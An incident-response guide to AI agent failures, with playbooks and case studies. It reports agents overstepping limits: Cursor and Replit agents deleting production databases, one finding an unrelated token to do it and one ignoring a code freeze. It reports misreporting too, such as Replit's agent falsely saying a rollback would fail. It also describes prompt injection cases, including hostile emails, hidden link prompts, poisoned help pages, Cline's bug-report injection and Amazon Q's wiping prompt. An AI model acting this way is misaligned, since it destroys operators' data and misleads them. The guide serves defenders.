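EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a retrieval attack on a widely used product. A hostile email could sit in a mailbox until its owner asked Copilot about something related. Copilot would then retrieve the email alongside confidential material, without the owner clicking on anything. The security company Aim Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected. The case therefore shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often attacks occur. It also shows how broad a retrieval source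 can be, since anyone who knows an employee's address can add a document to the source of an assistant that reads mail.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers found that companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, with links that carried a hidden instruction for the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but the count doesn't show how many assistants followed them. The companies were promoting themselves, but a fraudster could use the same method. A team that searched only its document index would miss the instruction, because it arrived through a link and stayed in the assistant's memory.

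### Why memory is hard to clean

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing records derived from a bad memory record, such as summaries, and quarantining them before deletion. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work in which incomplete deletion left traces in agents' memory. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, counts two kinds of failed repair, those that leave the malicious meaning in place and those that remove good entries along with it.

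One measure combines these concerns. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 planted entries and scores each repair as follows:

recovery = harmonic mean of (share of planted entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

A repair that removes 90 per cent of the planted entries, keeps 80 per cent of the useful ones and scores 0.5 for resistance has an overall score of 0.42. The first two figures combine to give 0.85, which is then multiplied by 0.5. Doing nothing and wiping everything both score zero. Scanning entries for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look suspicious. Records of where each entry came from helped most. The format's developers also designed the test, but the result makes sense because a team that knows which session wrote each note can remove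 the notes from the bad sessions without having to judge their wording.

Delay makes the job harder. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for auditing memory after harm occurs, becomes less effective once there are enough planted memories to reinforce one another. The paper reports tests on only two versions of MINJA.

### The Coalition's Poison-RAG sample

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework includes a sample playbook called "Poison-RAG Detection and Response". The playbook is machine-readable and follows the style of CACAO, a standard format for security playbooks that different tools can share and run. It covers only one narrow form of poisoning, where someone changes the tags on items in a recommendation system to promote or hide products. A detector flags a suspicious tag, the system removes the item from the index, staff review the tags, and the system rebuilds the index and logs the incident.

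The sample doesn't match the framework's description of CACAO. Its type is "incident-response", which isn't among the eight playbook types the framework lists, and it branches with a "decision" step, whereas the framework lists "if", "while" and "switch". None of its actions contains a command or an instruction for a person to carry out. A team would have to rewrite this outline before any software could execute it. The framework's sample for poisoned training data is closer to usable, since it has a listed type and includes commands.

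The samples for MINJA and AgentPoison share these faults but add useful steps. In the MINJA sample, analysts receive a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes records, and in the AgentPoison sample, a person inspects the memory. But both start with automatic monitoring for unusual records and end if it finds none. They also need a way to start from a customer's complaint.

### A playbook for poisoned retrieval

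The steps below cover what the Poison-RAG sample leaves out. If harm is still occurring, the engineer first withdraws the tool involved.

| Step | What the team does | In the Poison-RAG sample? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm | Link the bad answer or action to a retrieved text, then rerun the question with and without it | Partly, through a detector for tags |
| 2. Freeze ingestion | Stop new and edited documents from entering the index | No |
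| 3. Snapshot the index | Copy passages, vectors, document versions and memory | No |
| 4. Quarantine the source | Hide the text, its copies and anything else from the same author | Yes, for one item |
| 5. Find every use | List the answers, actions and saved notes that followed each retrieval | No |
| 6. Rebuild | Recreate the index from a version older than the attack | Yes, from reviewed tags |
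| 7. Clear caches and memory | Delete stored answers and notes that derive from the text | No |
| 8. Retest | Repeat the affected questions and a set of ordinary ones | No |
| 9. Notify | Tell affected customers, the source's owner and anyone else who uses the source | Only the team that manages tags |

No published experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the evidence for individual steps is uneven. The tracing experiments support the fourth step's search beyond the retrieved texts, and the memory studies support the seventh step. The Coalition's recommendations to preserve the state of the vector database, quarantine data sources and reconstruct embeddings are expert advice rather than measured results.

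The team freezes the index before taking the snapshot because further updates may overwrite the poisoned version during the copy. A freeze also blocks legitimate updates, such as a product recall notice, so someone needs authority to approve urgent additions by hand.

The trusted version in the sixth step has to predate the attacker's planting of the poisoned content, which may have happened weeks before the first complaint. Going back that far also discards legitimate edits, which the team has to review before restoring. If nobody can tell when the attacker first got in, rebuilding from the original documents is safer than using an old copy of the index.

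*Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that rolling back the agent itself may lead it to repeat actions it has already taken, such as a payment. The agent tends to phrase the request slightly differently the second time, so the receiving system treats it as new. The team should give the restored agent a record of completed actions and block it from repeating any that can't be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey include any way to roll back, so there is little research to guide rollback.

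If harmful actions continue after the clean-up, the team should treat the agent as compromised and revoke its access.

### One page, 300 sessions and 12 tool calls

Suppose someone uses a contractor's stolen password to edit the retailer's help page on recalls. They add a false claim that all bookcases are under recall, and an instruction for support systems to email the customer's order details to a claims address at an outside domain. Two weeks later, a customer asks why a stranger knows what she bought.

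The team confirms the link, freezes the help pages, copies the index and hides the page. The logs record document versions, so the team can see that the assistant retrieved the page in 900 sessions that month, but only 300 of them came after the edit. In 12 of those 300, the assistant then made a tool call.

| What happened | Sessions | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed order details to the outside address | 7 | Contact the customer the same day |
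| Made a tool call that the customer had requested | 3 | Check the details and leave it |
| Sent an email, but the trace lacks the recipient | 2 | Treat as a leak until the mail server's log shows otherwise |
| No tool call, but the answer repeated the false recall | 108 | Send a correction |
| No tool call and no false claim | 180 | Keep the record |

The team starts with the 12 tool calls, which one person can read in under half an hour at two minutes each. Reading all 300 sessions would take ten hours, or a morning for three people. Reading them all is worth doing because a search for "recall" would miss answers that made the same claim in other words. The mail server shows that both unclear emails went to the retailer's own warehouse, so the number of leaks stays at seven.

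The list of 300 sessions is still incomplete because four of them saved the claims address as a memory note, and 11 later sessions loaded one of those notes without retrieving the page. One of the 11 sent a customer's order details to the stranger, which was the eighth leak. A team that searched only for the page would have missed this leak and left the notes in place, where they could cause more.

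After rebuilding the index and deleting the notes, the team retests in a copy of the system with the email tool disconnected. Ordinary sessions are a weak test because only 7 in 300 led to a leak, so the team replays the sessions that went wrong. If the planted text triggers the email in half of those replays, a repair that does nothing has about a 3 per cent chance of passing five in a row.

The retailer also adds a filter for hidden or suspicious instructions, which needs its own test. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned sources, each with and without a defence. They found that defences could prevent some attacks but also introduce new wrong answers. The team should therefore run its questions under all four conditions. Comparing the two runs on clean sources shows whether the filter blocks the real recall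 notices.

The team then tells eight customers exactly which details left the company, and tells the 108 who got the false answer that their bookcases are not under recall. It also warns the contractor, whose password may open other systems. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends letting users and auditors reopen a repair that the organisation believes is complete. The retailer can do this by including a reply address in the notice and assigning a named person to read the replies, since a customer may be the first to notice a copy that the team missed.

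## Cases of hijacked agents, and a playbook for responding to them

Removing a poisoned document is not enough if an outsider can still influence the agent's memory, tools or credentials. Companies have published accounts of several real cases of compromised agents and stolen agent credentials.

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. Cline is an open-source coding tool whose developers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. The table shows how each response went. For Drift, it covers the response of one customer, the internet company Cloudflare.

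| | Drift, at Cloudflare (2025) | Amazon Q (2025) | Cline (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | 9 August: a stranger tests a Cloudflare token | 13 July: malicious code enters the public source code | 1 January: a researcher reports a flaw |
| Detection | 23 August: Salesforce and Salesloft alert Cloudflare | 23 July | 9 February: the researcher publishes the flaw |
| Containment | 20 August: Salesloft revokes tokens; 25 August: Cloudflare disables the Drift account | 24 July: Amazon releases a clean version | 9 February: Cline removes the agent; 17 February: it revokes the exposed token |
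| Notice | 2 September: Cloudflare tells its customers | 23 July: security bulletin | 17 February: security advisory |
| Scope | Text of support cases, including 104 Cloudflare tokens | Every copy of version 1.84.0, though the code could not run | Anyone who installed version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool |

Outsiders seem to have raised the alarm in all three cases, so a response plan triggered only by internal alerts would have started late or not at all.

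### Stolen tokens at Drift's customers

Drift used OAuth tokens to reach its customers' Salesforce systems, which hold sales contacts and support cases. These tokens let one application act for a user in another without the user's password. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment, took the customers' tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August to export data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder did not need to manipulate the chatbot, so a team that reviewed only its conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

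Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline, accurate to the second, of the theft of its data. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system at 22:14 on 12 August, spent parts of the next two days counting records and checking limits, and then stayed away for nearly 48 hours. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs. Meeting OWASP's 15-minute deadline for containment would not have prevented the theft once the copying began, but the company had four and a half days before that to notice a stranger using Drift's account. Salesloft later told its partners to suspect any Drift connection from outside a published list of network addresses, and it identified the address used for the intruder's first login as malicious. Cloudflare now recommends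 restricting connections by address, which might have stopped the theft on the first evening.

The known scope of the breach grew after Salesloft's first notice, which said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, reported that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The software company Elastic investigated even though it had received no notice that it was affected, and found one exposed mailbox containing a few potentially valid credentials. The lack of a notice from a vendor is therefore weak evidence that a customer is safe.

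The security company TrendAI traces a similar breach in 2026, at the web hosting company Vercel, to OAuth tokens stolen from Context.ai, which makes an AI tool. One of the tokens gave the attacker access to a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel, too, found more compromised accounts after its first announcement.

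Salesloft revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which stopped one kind of theft but did not remove the intruder. Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. According to a Cloud Security Alliance article, the attackers also kept a separate identity that would have let them return after losing the tokens. Customers who had connected other services with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

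### A prompt to wipe computers in Amazon Q

According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the extension's build system held a GitHub token with inappropriate permissions. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source, which the automated release process then shipped to users. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* describes a prompt that told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the affected version on 17 July and discovered the problem six days later, after security researchers flagged it. AWS says it found the cause while investigating a related security issue.

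AWS concluded that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, mentions speculation that a working version could have put a million developers at risk. The attacker's mistake, or perhaps restraint, protected developers during those six days, so the absence of damage does not show that the response was fast enough. McLaughlin, in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*, criticised how long the company took to tell customers.

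AWS revoked the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. None of this removed the code from computers that already had it, so AWS told users to stop using every installed copy, including other developers' modified copies.

### Cline deletes the wrong token

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes an incident that continued after the agent involved was gone. Cline had set up the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, in December 2025 to read every new bug report on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Instructions hidden in a report's title could make the agent tamper with files that Cline's nightly release process would later load, exposing the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

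The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January and followed up three times without getting the flaw fixed. He published it on 9 February (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). Within 30 minutes Cline had removed the agent and begun replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The management page they checked afterwards didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens.

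The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have Cline credentials that still worked. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked them all. Six days later, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of the tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on users' machines. Upgrading Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

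Cline gives the exposure window as about eight hours, the time the unauthorised version was available. But the token stayed usable for eight days after Cline removed the agent. An outsider may have had it for longer, because Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release process dating from 31 January. He considers the bug-report agent the most obvious way in, but nobody has proved this. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's project, so his tests don't explain the failures.

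Cline now requires staff to confirm a revocation by checking the credential itself, for example by trying to use it. This test takes a minute or two, and in February it would have revealed the error on the first day.

### How far to trust a case report

These cases can't show how often outsiders hijack agents. Companies tend to publish a report when customers need to act or someone else has already disclosed the problem, and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. The figure of 700 organisations for Drift measures how far one theft spread. That theft could be counted as one incident or as 700 victims, but neither count measures how often such thefts happen.

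It is also hard to tell whether a different response would have worked better. The evidence is clearest in the Cline case, where the attacker used the token that staff had failed to revoke. A warning on 20 August instead of 23 August would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace the tokens in the stolen text, but it couldn't have prevented the theft, which ended on 17 August. Restricting connections by IP address might have stopped the theft, but an intruder with access to Drift's own cloud environment might have found a way to connect from there.

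The companies also decide what to leave out. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were stored where they were. In a later summary, Mandiant said that the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but didn't say how the intruder got them. These reports are good evidence of what can go wrong and in what order, but weaker evidence of why.

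### Four routes to the same log entry

Suppose that two days after the furniture retailer deletes the forum post, its database records three more address changes by the support assistant. An outsider could have caused these changes in four ways, each requiring a different repair.

| Route | What has happened | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The assistant read hostile text in an email, page or file | The text appears in the session's input before the change, and sessions without it are normal |
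| Memory | The assistant loaded a note that an earlier session saved | Sessions with harmless input go wrong, and a copy with empty memory behaves normally |
| Tool or connector | A tool's code, description or replies now contain hostile instructions | The text first appears in a tool's description or result, and other agents using that tool are also affected |
| Stolen credential | Someone is using the assistant's database key directly | The database has a change that matches no trace, often from an unfamiliar network address |

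As in the retailer's first incident, the application log looks the same in every case, because the credential is valid and the account is allowed to make the change. To tell the routes apart, the team needs both the assistant's traces and the database's record of where each connection came from.

Teams can easily miss attacks that arrive through tools if they log only the calls an agent makes and not the text that comes back. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends also recording messages sent over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Injected prompts do not always come from criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its measures against abuse, had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions. The company said it would stop.

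Turning off the assistant helps test whether something else is using its credential. If changes continue under its account, another person or program is using the credential. If they stop, the credential may still be stolen, since a thief can wait, as Cloudflare's intruder did for nearly two days.

Attackers can also combine routes. Planted instructions probably led to a stolen credential at Cline, while the attacker at Amazon used a credential to compromise a tool and put instructions in it. The team should therefore record how the attacker got in separately from what the attacker can still use, because closing the entry point may not remove the attacker's remaining access.

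The Coalition's sample playbook for prompt injection makes only part of this distinction. It calls for suspending the session if the instructions came from a user, filtering or re-ranking the documents if they came from the web, and taking the agent offline if they were in its configuration. Separate samples cover poisoned memory and stolen cloud credentials, but the prompt injection playbook never leads to either. Its only steps after containment are to alert the security team and log the incident. A team in Cline's position could have completed every step and still left the token active.

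### Graduated containment

Responders rarely need to stop everything at once, but they sometimes need to stop more than the agent. The steps below are ordered roughly from narrowest to widest in scope.

| Step | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one connector | Every feature that depends on the link | Other connectors, and data the attacker has already copied |
| Make the agent read-only | Customers wait for changes and payments | Theft of data, which needs only read access |
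| Require approval for each action | Staff time and slower service | Harmful actions that look normal, and direct use of a stolen credential |
| Pause memory writes | The agent forgets what it learns during the incident | Harmful notes it has already saved |
| Stop the agent | The whole service | Tokens that are still valid, and tasks it has passed to other agents |
| Stop everything that trusted its output | Possibly several services | People who have already acted on the output |

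Even the narrowest step can be disruptive. When Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform as a precaution, activity records stopped syncing to Salesforce, users could no longer import Salesforce records, and sales forecasts became outdated or inaccessible. Clari/Salesloft staff then had to help each customer reconcile the two sets of data before restoring the connection.

The right step depends on the attack route. Making Drift's account read-only would not have protected Cloudflare, because the intruder only needed to read data. Read-only access would work well for the retailer's address changes. Pausing memory writes helps only if the team also stops the assistant from loading old notes.

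If only the assistant's software enforces approval, an attacker with a stolen database key can bypass it, so the database has to enforce the check. Reviewing 180 tool calls a day at one minute each would take three hours, and a tired reviewer may start accepting everything. According to CyberScoop, the six agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 calls for human sign-off on high-impact actions and lets system designers decide which actions qualify. The retailer could require approval for address changes but not for looking up a delivery date.

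Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the tokens it was using. An OAuth access token often expires within about an hour, but anyone who holds the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens. The short-lived credentials that the agencies recommend limit how long a forgotten token remains useful, but they don't replace revocation.

Tasks that an agent has handed off can also continue after it is stopped. Suppose that before the engineer stopped the retailer's assistant, it passed 26 requests to the refund agent, which has completed 19. The refund agent will pay the other seven unless someone intervenes. It may be working correctly, with clean memory and uncompromised credentials, and still send money to the attacker because it treats the assistant's requests as legitimate. If the team can't quickly tell which of the seven are genuine, it should pause the refund agent's queue.

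### A playbook for a compromised agent

A team should open this playbook if harmful actions continue after it has removed a poisoned document, or if a system records an action by the agent that doesn't appear in the agent's traces. It should also open the playbook if it finds hostile text in the agent's memory, configuration or tools, or if it receives a credible warning from a vendor or an outside researcher. The team can start before it knows how the attack reached the agent.

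| Step | What the team does | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit the harm | Withdraw the most dangerous tool, then copy the agent's memory and working context | If harm continues, stop the agent and revoke its credentials |
| 2. Match actions to traces | Compare the agent's traces with the logs of the systems it can reach | If any action has no trace, treat the credential as stolen and go to step 4 at once |
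| 3. Identify the route | Check inputs, memory notes and tool versions | If the evidence is unclear, treat all four routes as open |
| 4. Rotate credentials | Replace every credential the attacker could have obtained, and test the old ones | If an old one still works, return to step 1 |
| 5. Check downstream | Find every agent, automated job and person that received the agent's output | If another agent acted on hostile instructions, open a case for it too |
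| 6. Remove the cause | Delete the hostile text or notes, replace the tool, and remove any accounts the attacker added | If nobody can tell when the compromise began, rebuild the agent from trusted parts |
| 7. Return in stages | Restore read access, then actions with approval, then normal operation | If an unexplained action occurs, return to step 1 |

The sequence combines published advice with lessons from the three cases, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

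The list of credentials in the fourth step has to include those the agent could reach indirectly. The agent at Cline, for example, had limited permissions on GitHub and no direct access to the publishing tokens. The list should also include secrets in any stolen data. Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into support requests, so its staff built tools to scan the stolen text for likely Cloudflare credentials. They found 104 tokens, replaced each one when they found it, and saw no sign of misuse.

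When replacing a credential, a team usually issues the new one, moves its own software over and then revokes the old one. This avoids an interruption, but the attacker keeps access in the meantime. If someone is actively using a stolen credential, the team should revoke it first and accept the interruption. In either case, the team should then try the old credential on the system that accepted it, to confirm that it no longer works. It should test every old credential rather than a sample, because if each manual replacement had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 104 replacements would be about 65 per cent.

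The fifth step starts from the earliest possible time of compromise, not the first alert. At the retailer, the team cancels any fraudulent requests among the seven in the queue, checks the 19 completed refunds against customers' orders, and searches the refund agent's memory for the hostile text. The team also asks whether staff copied anything from the assistant into another system. If the compromised agent writes or publishes software, this step also covers everyone who installed that software, as it did for Amazon Q and Cline.

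Before the agent goes back into service, the team should show that the old credentials fail, that memory and tools match trusted versions, and that the team has dealt with every downstream task. Logging should be good enough to reveal the same attack if it happens again. If the team never found out how the attacker got in, the agent should restart with new credentials, empty memory and freshly installed tools. As with any other restart, someone other than the engineer who made the repair should make the decision.

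Responders can also restore service in stages. Mandiant checked that Salesloft's main platform was technically separate from Drift, and on 7 September Salesloft announced that Salesforce had reconnected to that platform. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Salesforce kept Drift disabled. Salesloft brought back Drift's basic chat and reporting on 16 September, then gradually reconnected outside services.

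Some agents shouldn't be put back into service after an incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, suggests considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value. Cline permanently removed the agent that sorted its bug reports, and any future automation there will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands.

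## Cases of agents doing damage with valid access, and a playbook for unsafe tool actions

In the Cline incident, revoking the right token would have shut the intruder out. When an agent does harm on its own with valid access, there may be no intruder to shut out and no planted text to delete. Most of the response is then finding out what the agent changed and undoing as much of it as possible.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

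On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too.

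The agent used a Railway token, according to both companies involved. Crane says PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it was stored on the user's machine. Both reproduce the request, which went to Railway's own API. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) instead describes an AWS key and a separate search for the backups, which would have led a responder to revoke the wrong key. Smith relies on an interview with the head of a company that sells protection for such keys.

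The companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. Either way, PocketOS didn't know that its token for managing web domains could also delete its database.

| Time | What happened |
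|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | The agent deletes the volume; within ten minutes Crane alerts Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X |
| Saturday | Drivers arrive to collect cars, and the rental companies have no record of them |
| Saturday | PocketOS restores a three-month-old backup and helps customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't tell Crane whether it can recover the data |
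| Sunday | Crane announces that Railway has restored the data |

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in contact. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own, so the data had survived the weekend. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on PocketOS's screen. Only Railway could restore the data, because PocketOS couldn't reach those copies and neither Cursor nor Anthropic hosted the data.

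Some Railway staff may not have known this was possible. Eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume with the same API request, apparently without an agent. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asked for any copy Railway might have, and an employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Much of PocketOS's delay seems to have come from reaching someone who knew about the disaster backups and could use them. A company can ask its hosting provider in advance which backups it keeps that customers can't see, and who can restore them on a weekend.

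Another Railway customer asked for the same help after a command inside the database had destroyed its tables (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The customer was told on the forum that Railway can bring back a deleted volume but can't reverse a command that a working database has carried out. The customer had saved a snapshot before restarting anything and was trying to recover the data from the database's own log of changes.

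Railway now applies its dashboard's 48-hour delay on deletions to its API as well. The delay for a Friday afternoon deletion ends on Sunday afternoon, so a company that checks its systems only on weekdays could still find out too late.

### Replit's agent and the backup that did exist

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a database with records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using the agent to build an app. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The loss was smaller than many headlines suggested. Lemkin said publicly, possibly to heise online, that the data was real but the app was a demonstration.

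Replit's agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that the agent lacked the right internal documentation, according to TechTarget. That could account for the wrong answer, but not for the deletion. The deletion was possible because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and the company soon began separating them. Responders still need to know which kind of restore to use, because Replit warns in its documentation that an ordinary rollback doesn't restore the production database, which needs a separate point-in-time restore.

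Both agents produced written admissions when their users questioned them. Crane presents the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules as evidence of what went wrong. But a model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may be only a plausible story. The Replit agent was just as confident in its answer about backups, which was wrong. A responder can use these statements as leads and check them against records that the agent didn't write.

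### Three labels for one outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their spending went down in one region of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was extremely limited and no customer had enquired about it.

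These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon did not deny that AI tools were involved, but called their involvement a coincidence and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that nobody else had to approve the change. If all of this is right, either tighter permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage.

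Amazon argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The case of the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand supports that view. Abdelwahab argues that agents differ because a person typing a command knows why they are doing it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Madden (2026) calls such cases tool failures in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools.

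| Label | What the team would fix | What it could leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Add a delay or confirmation before deletion | An agent with far more access than its task needs |
| Access failure | Narrow the role and require a second approval | An agent that makes the same bad choice within its new limits |
| AI incident | Change the agent's instructions, model or approval settings | A role that lets a person or script cause the same outage |

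A single label also distorts an organisation's statistics. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but a company that files every such outage as user error would be unlikely to find that evidence even if it existed. Public databases have the opposite problem. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) classes the outage as an AI incident in an AI-generated summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026) is more useful to an investigator because it records both the allegation and Amazon's denial.

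The question came up again at Amazon in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. A briefing note for a meeting about the outages mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools, and that the engineer in that incident had followed inaccurate advice an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Filing this as human error would leave the wiki uncorrected, and it could mislead another agent.

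An incident record can avoid the argument with separate fields for what acted, what allowed the action and what made the harm hard to undo. For PocketOS, the entries would be an agent that deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, a token with access to the whole account, and an API that deleted data without a delay. Cursor, PocketOS and Railway could then each work on the part they control.

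### Cyera's 188 cases

PocketOS and Replit became famous partly because their users posted about them. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) looked beyond such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the data security company Cyera. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, research, the security press and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system did direct harm without an outside attacker.

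| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Poor access controls, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems, such as stalled robotaxis | 30 |
| Silent errors, such as invented records or false test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| Sum | 218 |

The category counts add up to 30 more than the 188 cases, possibly because some cases belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Several entries also need checking. Some of PocketOS's data is listed as permanently lost, although Crane and Railway both say Railway restored it, and the disputed account of Kiro is treated as fact. Three incidents involve bills of exactly $47,000, so Halamish and Tokarev may have counted one story more than once. Other examples rest on a single user's report on GitHub.

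Like the case reports on hijacked agents, the collection is better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often. In the typical case, a coding agent had a legitimate task and took a destructive step to complete it, without having to get confirmation first. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Greater publicity would also produce more reports. Channel Dive, a trade publication, gives a far lower count, with at least nine documented cases of agents wiping data or destroying live systems since the previous year.

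Cyera has a commercial interest in the larger number because it sells Agent Guardian, a product meant to protect against this risk. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of Cyera's series promoting that product. That doesn't make the cases false, but a team should read the underlying reports before using the figures in a budget request.

### A playbook for unsafe tool actions

This playbook covers harmful changes an agent made with valid permissions, when nothing points to an outsider. The team should switch to the compromised-agent playbook if it finds hostile text or a login it can't explain. The steps draw on the cases above, but nobody has tested them as a sequence.

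| Step | What the team does | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halt queued actions | Stop the agent, its scheduled jobs and any requests it has passed to other systems | Asking the agent to repair the damage |
| 2. List completed actions | Collect records from the systems that received them, such as the database, payment company and mail server | Relying on the agent's summary |
| 3. Sort the actions | Mark each one reversible, compensable or permanent, and note any deadline | Accepting the first claim that data is gone |
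| 4. Restore | Load a backup that the agent couldn't reach into a separate copy, then move back what is missing | Overwriting genuine changes made since the backup |
| 5. Correct people's records | Repair bookings, bills and messages, including those held by other companies | Stopping when the database works again |
| 6. Re-grant narrower permissions | Give the agent only what its task needs, with limits that other software enforces | Adding another written warning to its instructions |

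Halting the agent comes first because it may respond to its own mistake by making more changes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by building on it. The containment options for a hijacked agent also work here, though there is usually no attacker to lock out.

An action is reversible if the team can restore the earlier state. It is compensable if the team can't do that but can make up for it with another action, such as a new payment or a correction. It is permanent if neither is possible. The class can change with time. A deletion with a 48-hour delay is reversible on the first day and may be permanent on the third. The team should therefore start with the closest deadline, even if a larger loss has a later one. "Permanent" is provisional until the company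 that stores the data has checked its own copies, and the severity rating should allow for the worst case until then.

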